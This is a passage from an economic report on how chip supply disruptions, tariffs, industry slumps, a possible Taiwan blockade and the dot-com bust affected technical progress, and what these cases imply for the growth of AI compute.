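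The effect on carmakers was much like that in the server example. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico within about a month and cut production in the United States and Canada. In November China began to exempt chips for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order. But Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports that the court ruling still applied in August 2026 and that the Dutch side was still withholding wafers.

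Nexperia's Chinese arm has since found other wafers. It says it began mass production on larger wafers less than 11 months after the cut-off, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (China Daily, 2026). This is the company's own account in a state newspaper, but the Dutch side also treats the new supply chain as real and is suing Wingtech and three others for $2 billion over it, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026).

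AI servers contain the same kinds of parts, yet the known stoppages were at car factories. Server makers build far fewer units and earn more on each, so they could probably pay more for scarce parts. Carmakers also have to test a replacement part for safety before using it. Still, if a very simple chip took most of a year to replace, an AI processor would take much longer.

### Helium and the war on Iran

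The war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, cut off supplies of helium, which every advanced chip factory needs to cool wafers and find leaks. There is no good substitute. Neon might cost 10,000 times as much, according to a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

Iran attacked the Ras Laffan gas complex in Qatar on 2 and 18 March, Taiwan News reports, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. That removed an estimated 27–30% of the world's helium supply, according to TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026). Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. It had bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

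In June, Petroni and Orru reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that helium prices had more than doubled but chip factories had kept running. They quote an analyst at Moody's, the credit-rating company, who says chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium and earn enough to outbid nearly all other users. Even with 30% of the supply gone, the rest was almost three times what chipmakers needed. Underground stores also held enough helium to supply them for more than a year.

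*The Chip Insider®–The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks of war. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses. GlobalFoundries, a smaller foundry, expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin each quarter.

The shortage has continued. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July to protect its own supply, according to Hsiao (2026) in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*. In October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* described a worldwide shortage affecting a range of industries. But in November a chemist told Marketplace she hadn't heard of any chip company closing a plant.

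The war also threatened Taiwan's electricity, because about a third of the island's liquefied natural gas came from Qatar. Hutcheson's finding suggests that chip factories had enough power in the first ten weeks. Taiwan could buy gas elsewhere, though, because its own ports stayed open.

### Who gets the memory?

The memory shortage of 2026 is larger than any of these cut-offs, although no government caused it. AI data centres need so much memory that other buyers can't get enough. HBM also takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, by Micron's estimate, so a factory that switches to HBM makes fewer gigabytes.

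Long-term supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to a December forecast by the market researcher IDC (described in Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects phone and PC shipments to shrink by about a quarter in two years. The 2026 figure for phones comes from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部*), and the 2025 figure for PCs follows from IDC's growth rates.

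| Worldwide shipments | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) | Change over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million | −25% |
| PCs | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million | −23% |

Much of this has already happened. Phone shipments fell a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 2027 figures are still forecasts, and IDC has cut its forecast for phones by 72 million since August.

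Buyers of cheap devices lose most. The industry sold 533 million phones for less than $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). That fall of 353 million is larger than the fall in the whole market, so sales of phones above $200 would rise by about 5%. Part of that rise comes from phones that used to cost $180 and now cost more than $200. In May IDC (2026) expected shipments to drop by 23% in the Middle East and Africa and by 6.3% in North America.

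AI companies pay higher prices too, but they get the memory. They will probably keep getting it, because new capacity is likely to go to AI and other servers first, according to Gangwar. IDC doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028. Hunt (2026) writes in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that even a fall in AI demand might not help PC buyers much.

However, AI companies can't take memory from phones and PCs for long. If AI already uses half of the supply and its demand grows 2.5-fold a year, as AI compute has, it would need all of today's capacity within about nine months. After that, AI could grow only as fast as memory makers build factories or chip designers find ways to use less memory. The estimate that AI uses half is rough, because not all of the reserved half is for AI. But the memory shortage could slow AI itself in 2027 or 2028, which helium and gallium never came close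 to doing.

### What a blockade of Taiwan would stop

Nobody has yet cut off Taiwan's chip exports. Chinese forces rehearsed a blockade in December 2025, but trade continued. Everything that follows is therefore a projection.

In a Taiwan crisis, AI companies couldn't get processors by outbidding other buyers, because almost the whole supply comes from TSMC's factories on the island and would disappear. In 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors, according to a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. Most of the advanced packaging that joins processors to HBM also takes place there.

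Chips are light enough to leave by air, so a partial blockade of the ports wouldn't necessarily stop exports. Taiwan's energy supply is more vulnerable because the island imports nearly all of its fuel. In *Lights Out?* (2025), a series of war games about a blockade, CSIS estimated that Taiwan's natural gas would run out in about ten days. Coal and oil would last longer. A chip factory needs uninterrupted power, and a wafer spends months in production, so even a short power cut can ruin many unfinished chips.

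A war could also destroy TSMC's factories or cut them off from their foreign suppliers. The factories depend on ASML for parts and maintenance, so China couldn't keep production going for long just by capturing them.

### What could other factories replace?

TSMC's first plant in Arizona has made advanced chips since late 2024, including Nvidia processors. As of early 2026, the company planned to start production at a second, more advanced plant there in the second half of 2027. It expects about 30% of its capacity for its most advanced chips to be in Arizona eventually, but probably not before 2030.

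Packaging may limit Arizona's chip production for longer than wafer capacity does. When Nvidia showed its first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant nearby that it expects to open in early 2028. Until then, a blockade of Taiwan could leave Arizona with processors that nobody can package in large numbers.

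If the US government reserved all production at TSMC's Arizona plants for AI, the plants could replace more AI chips than their size suggests, because phones and other products use much of TSMC's capacity. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories outside Taiwan, but Nvidia would have to adapt each chip design to the other company's manufacturing process, which could take a year or more.

Building new factories would take longer still. The 2021 study estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Epoch AI's figure of four to five years for a new leading-edge factory suggests that three years is optimistic, especially if every country ordered the same machines at once.

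### How large would the loss be?

Published estimates of the economic damage are large but measure different things:

- Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world GDP, in the first year. A blockade without a war would cost about half as much.
- Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or any military response.
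- The 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association put the electronics industry's losses from a year without Taiwanese foundries at $490 billion in revenue.

All three are older than most of the AI boom, and none estimates the delay to AI. The delay formula can give a rough estimate. Developers still benefit from better chips during a spending freeze, but a complete halt in deliveries stops that too. If production halted for a year and then resumed at its old level and growth rate, compute would end up a year behind where it would have been.

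A one-year halt in the growth of training compute might delay capability by less than a year. If compute normally grows 5.2× a year and algorithms keep improving by 3× a year, the delay is ln(5.2) / ln(5.2 × 3) = 0.60 years, or about seven months. If algorithms improve only when researchers get more compute for experiments, the delay is the full year.

The leading labs could delay the effect by renting chips from other users, who have more than half of the world's AI compute. Doubling their compute this way would replace about five months of normal growth. A blockade of only a few months might therefore barely slow the labs if cloud companies could move other customers off quickly enough, but it would use up the labs' reserve of rentable chips.

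Destroyed factories would be much worse. Four years with almost no new chips would delay frontier AI by about two and a half to four years. Production in Arizona and South Korea would shorten the delay, while a global depression would lengthen it by reducing funding for new factories and data centres.

Chinese labs would also lose access to Nvidia's chips, but they could still buy Huawei's, which SMIC makes in mainland China. If SMIC's factories kept working, a war that stopped Taiwan's production could narrow the gap in compute between China and the United States.

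## What did earlier chip tariffs and chip slumps do to technical progress?

Chip tariffs and chip slumps have precedents, unlike a blockade of Taiwan. In the 1980s and 1990s, US trade measures moved profits and factories between countries without visibly slowing technical progress. Slumps have cut chipmakers' capital spending by as much as 40% in a year, yet the leading companies mostly brought out new generations of chips on time. Frontier AI would be less protected than chip technology was, because it needs many more chips each year as well as better ones.

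### The 1986 price floors on memory

In the early 1980s Japanese companies took over the market for DRAM, the working memory of a computer. Irwin (1996) reports in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that the American share of world sales fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986. By the end of 1985 Micron and Texas Instruments were the only American companies still making DRAM for sale to others. Micron accused its Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling abroad below a fair price. The Commerce Department also opened its own case and set preliminary duties averaging 40% on the newer DRAM chips.

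The two governments settled these cases with the Semiconductor Agreement of September 1986. Every quarter, the Commerce Department calculated each Japanese company's minimum US price from its costs. Japan also agreed to monitor its companies' prices in other countries. A secret side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign chipmakers would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years.

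The first minimum prices were based on old production data, and by late September the US price of a 256K chip, a common type of DRAM, had almost doubled. The same chips stayed cheap in Asia. Irwin recounts stories of traders who flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them into the US, saving more than $40,000 per carload.

In April 1987 President Ronald Reagan accused Japan of breaking the agreement and put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. He left out memory chips, which American manufacturers needed. The government lifted the tariffs on $135 million of these goods by November 1987 and on the rest in 1991.

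After that, Japanese companies followed their trade ministry's instructions to produce less. A 256K chip cost about $2.20 at the end of 1986 and $3.50 at the end of 1988, although memory chips normally get much cheaper over time. A boom in computer sales caused part of the rise. The price floors also applied to EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, but EPROM prices didn't jump. American companies had never stopped making EPROMs, so buyers had other suppliers. The agreement did the most harm where foreign companies already controlled the supply, as they do for AI chips today.

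American computer makers lost the most. Irwin cites a rough estimate that chip buyers lost $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign chipmakers gained $835 million. Baldwin (1994) points out in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the price floors didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their American competitors. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobby group of computer makers, and the 1991 version of the agreement dropped the price floors.

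The high prices also helped South Korean companies, which the agreement didn't cover. Irwin concludes that the prices sped up the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai into the DRAM market. Hyundai's chip business later became SK Hynix. American companies mostly stayed out. Seven of them, including IBM, backed a joint venture called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because other large buyers, such as Apple, wouldn't commit to buying its chips.

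There is little sign that any of this slowed memory technology. From 1970 to 1985, a new DRAM generation with four times the capacity appeared every three years. The 4-megabit chip then took four years and arrived in 1989, but the 16-megabit chip followed in 1991, back on the old schedule. The agreement and the slump of 1985 may each have contributed to the one-year delay. The agreement may also have helped the next generation, because it gave Japanese companies large profits that they could spend on research.

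### The 1991 duty on laptop screens

The 1987 tariff on Japanese laptops led many companies to assemble them in North America instead. Toshiba made 15,000 a month in Irvine, California, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Shifting Laptops From Southland to Japan*.

In 1991 the United States reversed this incentive. It lifted the laptop tariff and put a duty of about 63% on Japanese active-matrix screens, the best colour displays for laptops. A few small American screen makers had complained of dumping. The duty applied to screens imported separately but not to screens in finished laptops, so a company could avoid it by assembling its laptops abroad.

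Toshiba moved production of its colour laptops to Japan, and Apple made some of its own in Ireland and Canada. The Japanese screen maker Hosiden sold 60% of its exported active-matrix screens to the United States in 1990. It then stopped exporting them there because its customers had arranged to build their laptops elsewhere, according to Tech Monitor. The draft US tariff on Taiwan would create the same incentive to build servers outside the United States.

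The Commerce Department revoked the duty in June 1993, after some of the American screen makers that had welcomed it changed their minds. Apple then planned to bring some production back to a plant in Colorado, according to the Los Angeles Times' *End of Tariff May Add Jobs in U.S.* (1993).

The duty had not created an American industry. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, found in *Strategies and Policies for the Domestic Flat Panel Display Industry* that no company was mass-producing screens for portable computers in the United States. A separate duty on electroluminescent screens, used mainly in medical and industrial equipment, lasted longer. There were two American producers of these screens when the case began and only one by 2000, according to USITC's *Electroluminescent Flat Panel Displays From Japan* (2000).

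Screens kept getting better and cheaper during the dispute. Nearly half of the computers Toshiba sold in 1992 had colour screens, and by 1993 many colour laptops cost less than $3,000. Most of the manufacturing progress happened in Japan, where the duty didn't apply. But active-matrix colour screens were only about 12% of the market for portable screens in 1992, so this case is weak evidence about the effects of a tariff that covers most of an industry's equipment.

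### Five chip slumps

Since 1963 the chip industry has had 13 downturns, in which chip sales fell by an average of 8% and sales of chipmaking equipment by 21%, according to TechInsights, a research firm. *Semiconductor CapEx down in 2023* (Jewell, 2023) explains why investment swings more than sales. Shareholders support new factories during a boom, but a factory takes two to three years to build. If demand has weakened by the time it opens, the extra chips push prices down further, and companies cut their investment.

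The table compares five of these slumps. Chipmakers name each generation after a size in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean newer technology.

| Slump | World chip sales | Capex | Research spending | New generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | −17% | −32% in the US from 1985 to 1987 | No fall | 1-megabit DRAM on time in 1985, 4-megabit a year late |
| 2001 | −32% | −29% | −10%, then −1% in 2002 | Intel's 130 nm on time in 2001 |
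| 2009 | −10.5% | −40% | −10% | Intel's 32 nm on time in January 2010 |
| 2019 | −12% | −7% (equipment only) | −1% | TSMC's 5 nm on time in 2020, Intel's 10 nm about three years late |
| 2023 | −8.2% | −5.6% | Rose in the US from $58.8 billion in 2022 to $70 billion in 2024 | TSMC's 2 nm on time in late 2025 |

Jewell gives the fall in sales for 1985 and 2001. Later sales figures come from domain-b's *Global semiconductor sales fell 10.5 in 2009* (2010), Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductors Showed an Epic Slump in 2019* (2020) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group that had lobbied for the 1986 agreement. Research figures up to 2019 come from IC Insights' *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022). Capex figures come from Irwin's data for the 1980s; Villeneuve (*2002*) for 2001; Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor Industry CapEx Set for Steepest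 Decline Since 2008* for 2009; SEMI (2020), an association of equipment suppliers, for 2019; and Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024) for 2023.

Intel had planned its 10 nm generation for 2016 and had struggled to manufacture it ever since, so the delay doesn't show that the 2019 slump slowed progress. Generations have also become less frequent. TSMC took two years to go from 7 nm to 5 nm, but three to go from 3 nm to 2 nm. It had announced the 2025 date for 2 nm before the worst of the 2023 slump, so the longer interval probably reflects the difficulty of the technology. The table follows the leading companies, though, and leaves out those that fell behind.

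Slumps had a clearer effect on how many chips companies could make. Sales of chipmaking equipment fell 41% in 2001, and 65% in Taiwan (Semiconductor Digest, 2002). They fell 46% in 2009, then rose 148% in 2010 (SEMI, 2011). World capital spending more than doubled in 2010, to about 24% above its 2008 level.

Such rebounds used to be normal. In every case between 1983 and 2010, capex rose by at least 45% in the second year after a fall, according to IC Insights' *Semiconductor Industry Capex Forecast to Slump in 2019 and 2020* (2019). The pattern ended after the downturn of 2012 and 2013. American chipmakers took longer to recover from the 1985 slump, and their capex didn't pass its old peak until 1989.

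A cut in capital spending can cause a shortage after demand has recovered. In mid-2023 Jewell expected SK Hynix to reduce its capital spending by 50% and Micron by 42%. Factories they might have started that year would have opened in 2025 or 2026. AI demand is the main cause of the present memory shortage, but these cuts probably made it worse.

### Why research fell less than investment

A new generation of chips takes years of research before the first sale, and a company that stops halfway gets little for the money it has already spent. Postponing a factory costs less, especially when the company's existing factories have spare capacity.

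Chipmakers also fear missing the next generation of chips. Irwin reports that in 1978, storing a bit on a 16K memory chip came to cost the same as on the older 4K chip. Customers then switched quickly, and a company without a 16K chip could lose its sales within months. A chipmaker that cut research spending during a slump therefore risked having nothing to sell in the recovery.

Because of this fear, companies also kept preparing for the next generation of chips even as they stopped adding capacity. Spending on wafer-processing equipment fell 47% in 2009, and the vast majority of what remained was for technology upgrades, according to PresseBox (2010).

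Government money helped too, though not always much. From 1988 the US Defense Department gave $100 million a year for five years to Sematech, a group of American chipmakers that did research on manufacturing. If chipmakers spent the same 8.3% of sales on research as the wider electronic components industry, their own research budgets came to about $2.1 billion in 1989, so the grant added about 5% to them. Government support was much larger by the 2023 slump. In 2022 Congress had approved more than $50 billion for the chip industry, mostly for factories.

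SIA's *2025 Factbook* (2025) goes further and describes American research spending as consistently high regardless of the sales cycle. It notes that research spending has exceeded 15% of sales every year since 2001. But that share rises when sales fall faster than research spending, so it can hide a cut. Official figures in NCSES's *U.S. R&D performed, by semiconductor manufacturing and other selected industries* (2024) show that research spending by American makers of chips and other electronic components fell from $22.3 billion in 2008 to $20 billion in 2009, the same 10% fall as in the worldwide estimate. By 2010 the American total was above its 2008 level.

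### TSMC spends, Qimonda fails

At the start of 2009, TSMC planned to cut capital spending to $1.5 billion, from about $1.8 billion in 2008, according to CENS (2009), a Taiwanese news service. DIGITIMES reported that TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive that June and raised the plan to $1.9 billion, although he expected revenue to fall. In August the board approved $1.1 billion for 45 nm and 32 nm processes. By October TSMC had raised the plan to $2.7 billion, an increase it attributed to stronger demand for its 40 nm and 65 nm chips (TSMC, 2009).

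TSMC's revenue fell from $10.6 billion to $9 billion in 2009, while capex rose from about 17% of revenue to 30% (TSMC, 2010). In January 2010 Chang announced a further increase in capex to $4.8 billion, above its previous record of $3.3 billion in 2000. Liu (2010) reports that 94% of that budget was for the most advanced processes. TSMC spent about $5.9 billion in 2010 and still couldn't meet all of its customers' demand, as Chang told suppliers that December (Taipei Times, 2010).

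The higher spending didn't solve every technical problem. TSMC's 40 nm process produced too many faulty chips in 2009, which held up deliveries of graphics processors from AMD and Nvidia. But by the end of the year the process accounted for more than 9% of TSMC's wafer sales.

Chang's decision was less risky than its reputation as a bold bet against the market suggests. Orders had begun to recover in the second quarter, before he raised the budget. TSMC also stayed profitable throughout, and its 2009 net income of $2.7 billion was about as large as its capex, so it didn't have to persuade lenders to pay for new factories during a financial crisis.

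TSMC's competitors spent far less. UMC and Chartered each planned capital spending of $500 million for 2009, and SMIC planned $190 million. By January 2010, TSMC had 80–90% of the foundry market for the most advanced chips. It was already the largest foundry before the slump, so the slump probably widened its lead rather than creating it. UMC and GlobalFoundries, which had taken over Chartered, both gave up developing the most advanced processes in 2018. This is partly why AI developers now depend on one company in Taiwan.

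Qimonda, a German memory maker, had no such profits to draw on. Infineon had spun it off in 2006, shortly before DRAM prices collapsed. In December 2008 the state of Saxony, Infineon and a Portuguese bank agreed on a €325 million rescue, but Qimonda needed more money and filed for insolvency in January 2009. At the time, it was preparing a new generation of memory with "buried word lines", control wires that run below the chip's surface to make room for more memory cells.

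Qimonda's failure didn't end the development of buried word lines, because the other large memory makers also adopted them. Its customers could buy from those companies too, since the industry had too much capacity. The lasting effect was less competition. Elpida, a Japanese memory maker, survived 2009 with government support but went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it in 2013. That left most of the DRAM market to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three main makers of HBM.

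### Where the comparison with AI fails

Worldwide spending on chip research grew by 14.5% a year from 1978 to 2018, according to Electronic Design. At that rate, spending triples in about eight years, while AI developers have been tripling their spending on compute every year. A chipmaker that planned to match the industry's trend but kept its research budget flat for a year would end up 13% below its plan, while an AI developer that planned to triple its compute budget but kept it flat would end up 67% below.

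The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But that is an increase of only about 7% a year, which companies could sustain through most slumps.

Chipmakers protected research by cutting capital spending, because they could develop a new process on a small number of machines and build the large factories later. A frontier lab's research itself runs on large numbers of chips, so cutting the next data centre reduces research unless the lab can take chips from other uses.

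The comparison partly holds because AI developers benefit when chips improve, and judging by past slumps, chips would probably keep improving for a year or two after a crash. If price-performance improved at half its usual rate during a two-year spending freeze, compute for frontier training runs would arrive about 21 months late, instead of 18 months at the usual rate.

A long AI slump might do more damage than the 2009 slump did. Demand for computers and phones recovered quickly after 2009, which gave TSMC a reason to invest in its next processes. AI companies have since become the most important customers for advanced chips and memory. If they stopped buying for several years, chipmakers would lose much of the revenue that pays for new generations of chips, and sales to phone and PC makers might not replace it.

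## What did the dot-com bust do to the internet, and the AI winters to AI?

The dot-com bust of 2000–2002 halved investment in American telecoms networks and bankrupted many internet companies, but internet use grew throughout. The AI winters, two periods when funders lost faith in AI, did more damage. Some lines of research stopped for about a decade because they had few customers and depended on a handful of government agencies.

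### The crash of 2000

In the late 1990s, investors paid high prices for almost any company with an internet business. The Federal Reserve then raised its main interest rate from about 4.7% in early 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, which made safe bonds more attractive than speculative shares, as Smith (2025) recounts in *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy stock index, peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. It then lost more than 75%, or $5 trillion, according to Quartz, and did not regain its peak until April 2015.

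Interest rates can't have been the whole cause. The Federal Reserve cut its rate to 1.75% during 2001, and shares kept falling until October 2002. Many of the companies earned too little. The online shop Pets.com, for example, spent $300 million in 268 days and then closed.

New funding for start-ups fell quickly. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, invested about $105 billion in the United States in 2000, $41 billion in 2001 and $20 billion in 2003, according to their trade association. They didn't pass the 2000 total until 2018.

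Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to build networks. They cut their American capital spending from about $118 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003, according to the trade group USTelecom. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting that it had falsified its accounts. It had $107 billion in assets, and its bankruptcy was the largest in American history up to then.

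Their suppliers also lost sales. Revenue at Ciena, which made equipment for fibre networks, fell from $1.6 billion to $300 million, and world chip sales fell by about a third in 2001.

### Internet use from 1999 to 2005

The table tracks the technology over the same years. User numbers come from the International Telecommunication Union and the price series from William Norton, a network consultant. The Federal Communications Commission counted high-speed lines, defined as faster than 200 kilobits per second in at least one direction, and the Census Bureau measured online retail sales. Both traffic columns come from Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota. He estimated traffic on the main US networks in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* and published measurements for ESnet, the US Energy Department's research network, in *The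 Exaflood*.

| Year | Internet users worldwide (millions) | US backbone traffic in December (thousand terabytes) | ESnet traffic in June (terabytes) | US high-speed lines (millions) | Wholesale price per megabit per second, per month | US online retail sales (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 280 | 10–16 | 19 | 2.8 | $800 | $15 |
| 2000 | 410 | 20–35 | 36 | 7.1 | $675 | $28 |
| 2001 | 500 | 40–70 | 43 | 12.8 | $400 | $34 |
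| 2002 | 670 | 80–140 | 103 | 19.9 | $200 | $45 |
| 2003 | 780 | no estimate | 166 | 28.2 | $120 | $58 |
| 2004 | 910 | no estimate | 282 | 37.9 | $90 | $73 |
| 2005 | 1,030 | no estimate | 470 | 50.2 | $75 | $90 |

None of the measures of internet use fell in any year. Backbone traffic doubled annually through the worst of the crash, and Odlyzko's *Internet Traffic Growth* (2003) found that it was still growing at close to that rate. Online sales slowed most clearly, with growth dropping from almost 100% in 2000 to about 20% in 2001, then rising to about 30% in 2002.

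Traffic growth did slow later, but mostly after the crash, when investment was already recovering. Odlyzko puts US traffic at about 2 gigabytes per person per month at the end of 2006, or roughly 600,000 terabytes in total, which implies growth of about 50% a year from 2002. Hong Kong's residents used about six times as much data as Americans, yet its traffic growth slowed even more sharply, from 122% in the year to February 2005 to 11% three years later. That slowdown looks more like the result of a maturing market than of a shortage of money.

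Only the ESnet series has a measurement for every year. Traffic on the network grew 84% a year from 1990 to 1999 and 71% a year from 1999 to 2005. This is weak evidence about ordinary users, though, because the government paid for the network and scientists at national laboratories used it.

A company's business can grow even as its share price collapses. Amazon's shares lost 94% of their value between December 1999 and September 2001, while its annual sales rose from $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion.

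The internet might have spread faster without the bust. Several young companies that sold broadband over telephone lines failed in 2001, and one, NorthPoint, cut off about 100,000 customers when it shut down. By January 2005, the average South Korean downloaded 5.5 times as much data as the average American (Odlyzko, 2005, *Internet economics, Internet evolution, and misleading networking myths*). Much of that gap surely came from South Korea's crowded cities and its government's support for broadband, but the gap shows that the technology could support much heavier use than Americans made of it.

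### Why there was so much fibre

A fibre's capacity depends on the equipment at its ends, which can send many signals down one strand by giving each a different colour of light. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, American companies laid enough fibre to increase the total length fivefold, and better equipment multiplied the capacity of each strand by about 100. Together, these increases raised the potential capacity of the long-distance network about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

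Odlyzko's figures for 1997 explain the fourfold growth. Telephone calls took 45% of long-distance bandwidth and grew 10% a year. Companies' private data lines took another 45% and grew 40% a year. The internet took only 10%, but it doubled every year. After four years, total demand relative to 1997 would be:

0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ = 4.0

The builders expected far more because they believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. This had been nearly true between December 1994 and December 1996, when traffic grew about 90-fold. If traffic had doubled every 100 days for the next four years, it would have grown about 25,000-fold, and total demand about 2,500-fold. A network with 500 times the old capacity would then have been too small.

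The companies therefore misjudged demand for a technology that worked. Even if traffic had filled the network in 1997 and then doubled every year, it would have taken about nine years to use up the extra capacity. The internet could keep growing for years after the crash with very little new long-distance construction.

### Who gained from the unused fibre

Four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused, according to Smith. The owners had to sell it for whatever they could get. The Canadian company 360networks had spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable, and after it went bankrupt a buyer bought the cable for $18 million. In mid-2003 the equipment already installed on that cable could carry almost three times the internet traffic on all the transatlantic cables combined.

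The new owner had to recover only $18 million, plus running costs of about $10 million a year, so it could make money at prices that would have ruined the builder. Better equipment had already been lowering wholesale prices, which fell 16% in 2000. They fell faster after the crash, by 40% to 50% a year from 2001 to 2003.

Later companies built services on this cheap capacity. The connection needed to send video to 1,000 viewers at once, at 0.3 megabits per second each, would have cost about $240,000 a month in 1999 and $22,500 a month in 2005, the year YouTube started. Early that year, Google advertised a job negotiating purchases of unused fibre.

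The glut helped ordinary households less than this suggests, because long-distance transport was a small part of the cost of internet access. In late 2002, Odlyzko estimated that a broadband customer used about $3 worth of long-distance transport a month. The same use would have cost $16 at the 1999 price, a large share of a typical subscription. The rest of the cost was mostly in local networks, which cable and telephone companies kept extending because subscribers paid for them.

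Those subscribers were valuable enough that other companies took them over when a provider failed. Excite@Home, which ran the broadband service for several cable companies, collapsed in late 2001. AT&T moved about 850,000 of its customers to a new network within days.

Britain's railways had gone through something similar after the railway crash of the late 1840s. According to Odlyzko, their traffic and revenue grew tenfold between 1850 and 1900, while the length of track only tripled.

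### What happened to the people who joined the boom

The people who built the internet may have lost out even though traffic grew. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) used mandatory employer pay records to follow skilled workers in France from 1994 to 2015. The share of new skilled workers who started in information and communication technology (ICT) rose from 17% to 31% during the boom, then fell back to 19%.

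Workers who joined the ICT sector between 1998 and 2001 started on 5% higher pay than similar people in other industries, but by 2015 they earned 6% less. Over the first fifteen years of their careers, they earned about €18,000 (4%) less. The losses were spread across the whole range of workers, so a few very high earners didn't make up for the rest.

Hombert and Matray tested several explanations:

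- The boom might have attracted less able people. But workers who chose ICT between 1994 and 1996, before the boom could influence them, also ended up 6% behind.
- Demand for ICT workers might have stayed low after the crash. But people who entered ICT between 2003 and 2005 caught up with workers in other industries.
- Losing a job might have damaged careers. But almost all of the relative decline happened while people stayed in the same job.

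The best-fitting explanation is that technical skills went out of date unusually fast. Scientists and engineers suffered the long-term loss, while managers and business staff didn't. The newest version of the study, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), adds that investors gave a disproportionate share of their money to the firms whose workers later lost the most productivity.

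This means the boom hurt these workers' pay, which would probably have fallen behind even without a crash. Their work may still have been useful. In *Beware of tech bubbles* (2020), a summary for economists, Hombert and Matray point out that the boom may have raised productivity across the economy even though these workers didn't benefit.

Newer American data show a similar pattern. Bai (2025), in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, matched 39,000 start-ups to the online CVs of more than 700,000 graduates who worked for them between 2003 and 2018. To separate the effect of money from the effect of good opportunities, she predicted each local market's funding from its usual investors' activity elsewhere in the country. When local funding doubled, start-up employment rose by 39%, but departures rose by 44%. Technical staff who joined in such a market were about nine months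 behind in seniority after five years. Business staff were much less affected.

### Which start-ups lose their funding?

A crash also prevents some companies from starting. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) compared patents from venture-backed companies with other American patents, using a total of 2.68 million patents issued between 1976 and 2017. It measured a patent's importance partly by how often later patents cited it.

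In normal times, patents from early-stage start-ups were about three times as likely as other patents to be among the most-cited 1%, but in recessions they were only about twice as likely. The number of early-stage investments also fell by about 30% in recessions, while late-stage investments showed no clear change. Patents from late-stage companies were as good in recessions as at other times.

In a recession, the funds chose safer new companies and kept more of their money for the companies they already owned. Individual start-ups didn't become less inventive. Howell and colleagues cite an earlier finding by one of them, Richard Townsend, that after the dot-com crash, funds with heavy losses in information technology became more likely to abandon companies in unrelated fields such as biotechnology.

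A later version of the paper, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, traces the swings to early-stage investments in start-up hubs. The national effect is probably modest, because venture-backed companies filed only 3.6% of the patents in the study.

*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) looks at investment booms. It tracks 12,285 American start-ups, first funded between 1985 and 2004, until 2010. Those first funded in a busy quarter had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for those funded in a quiet one. But the busy-quarter start-ups that reached the stock market were worth about $54 million more than their quiet-quarter counterparts, and had more patents and citations.

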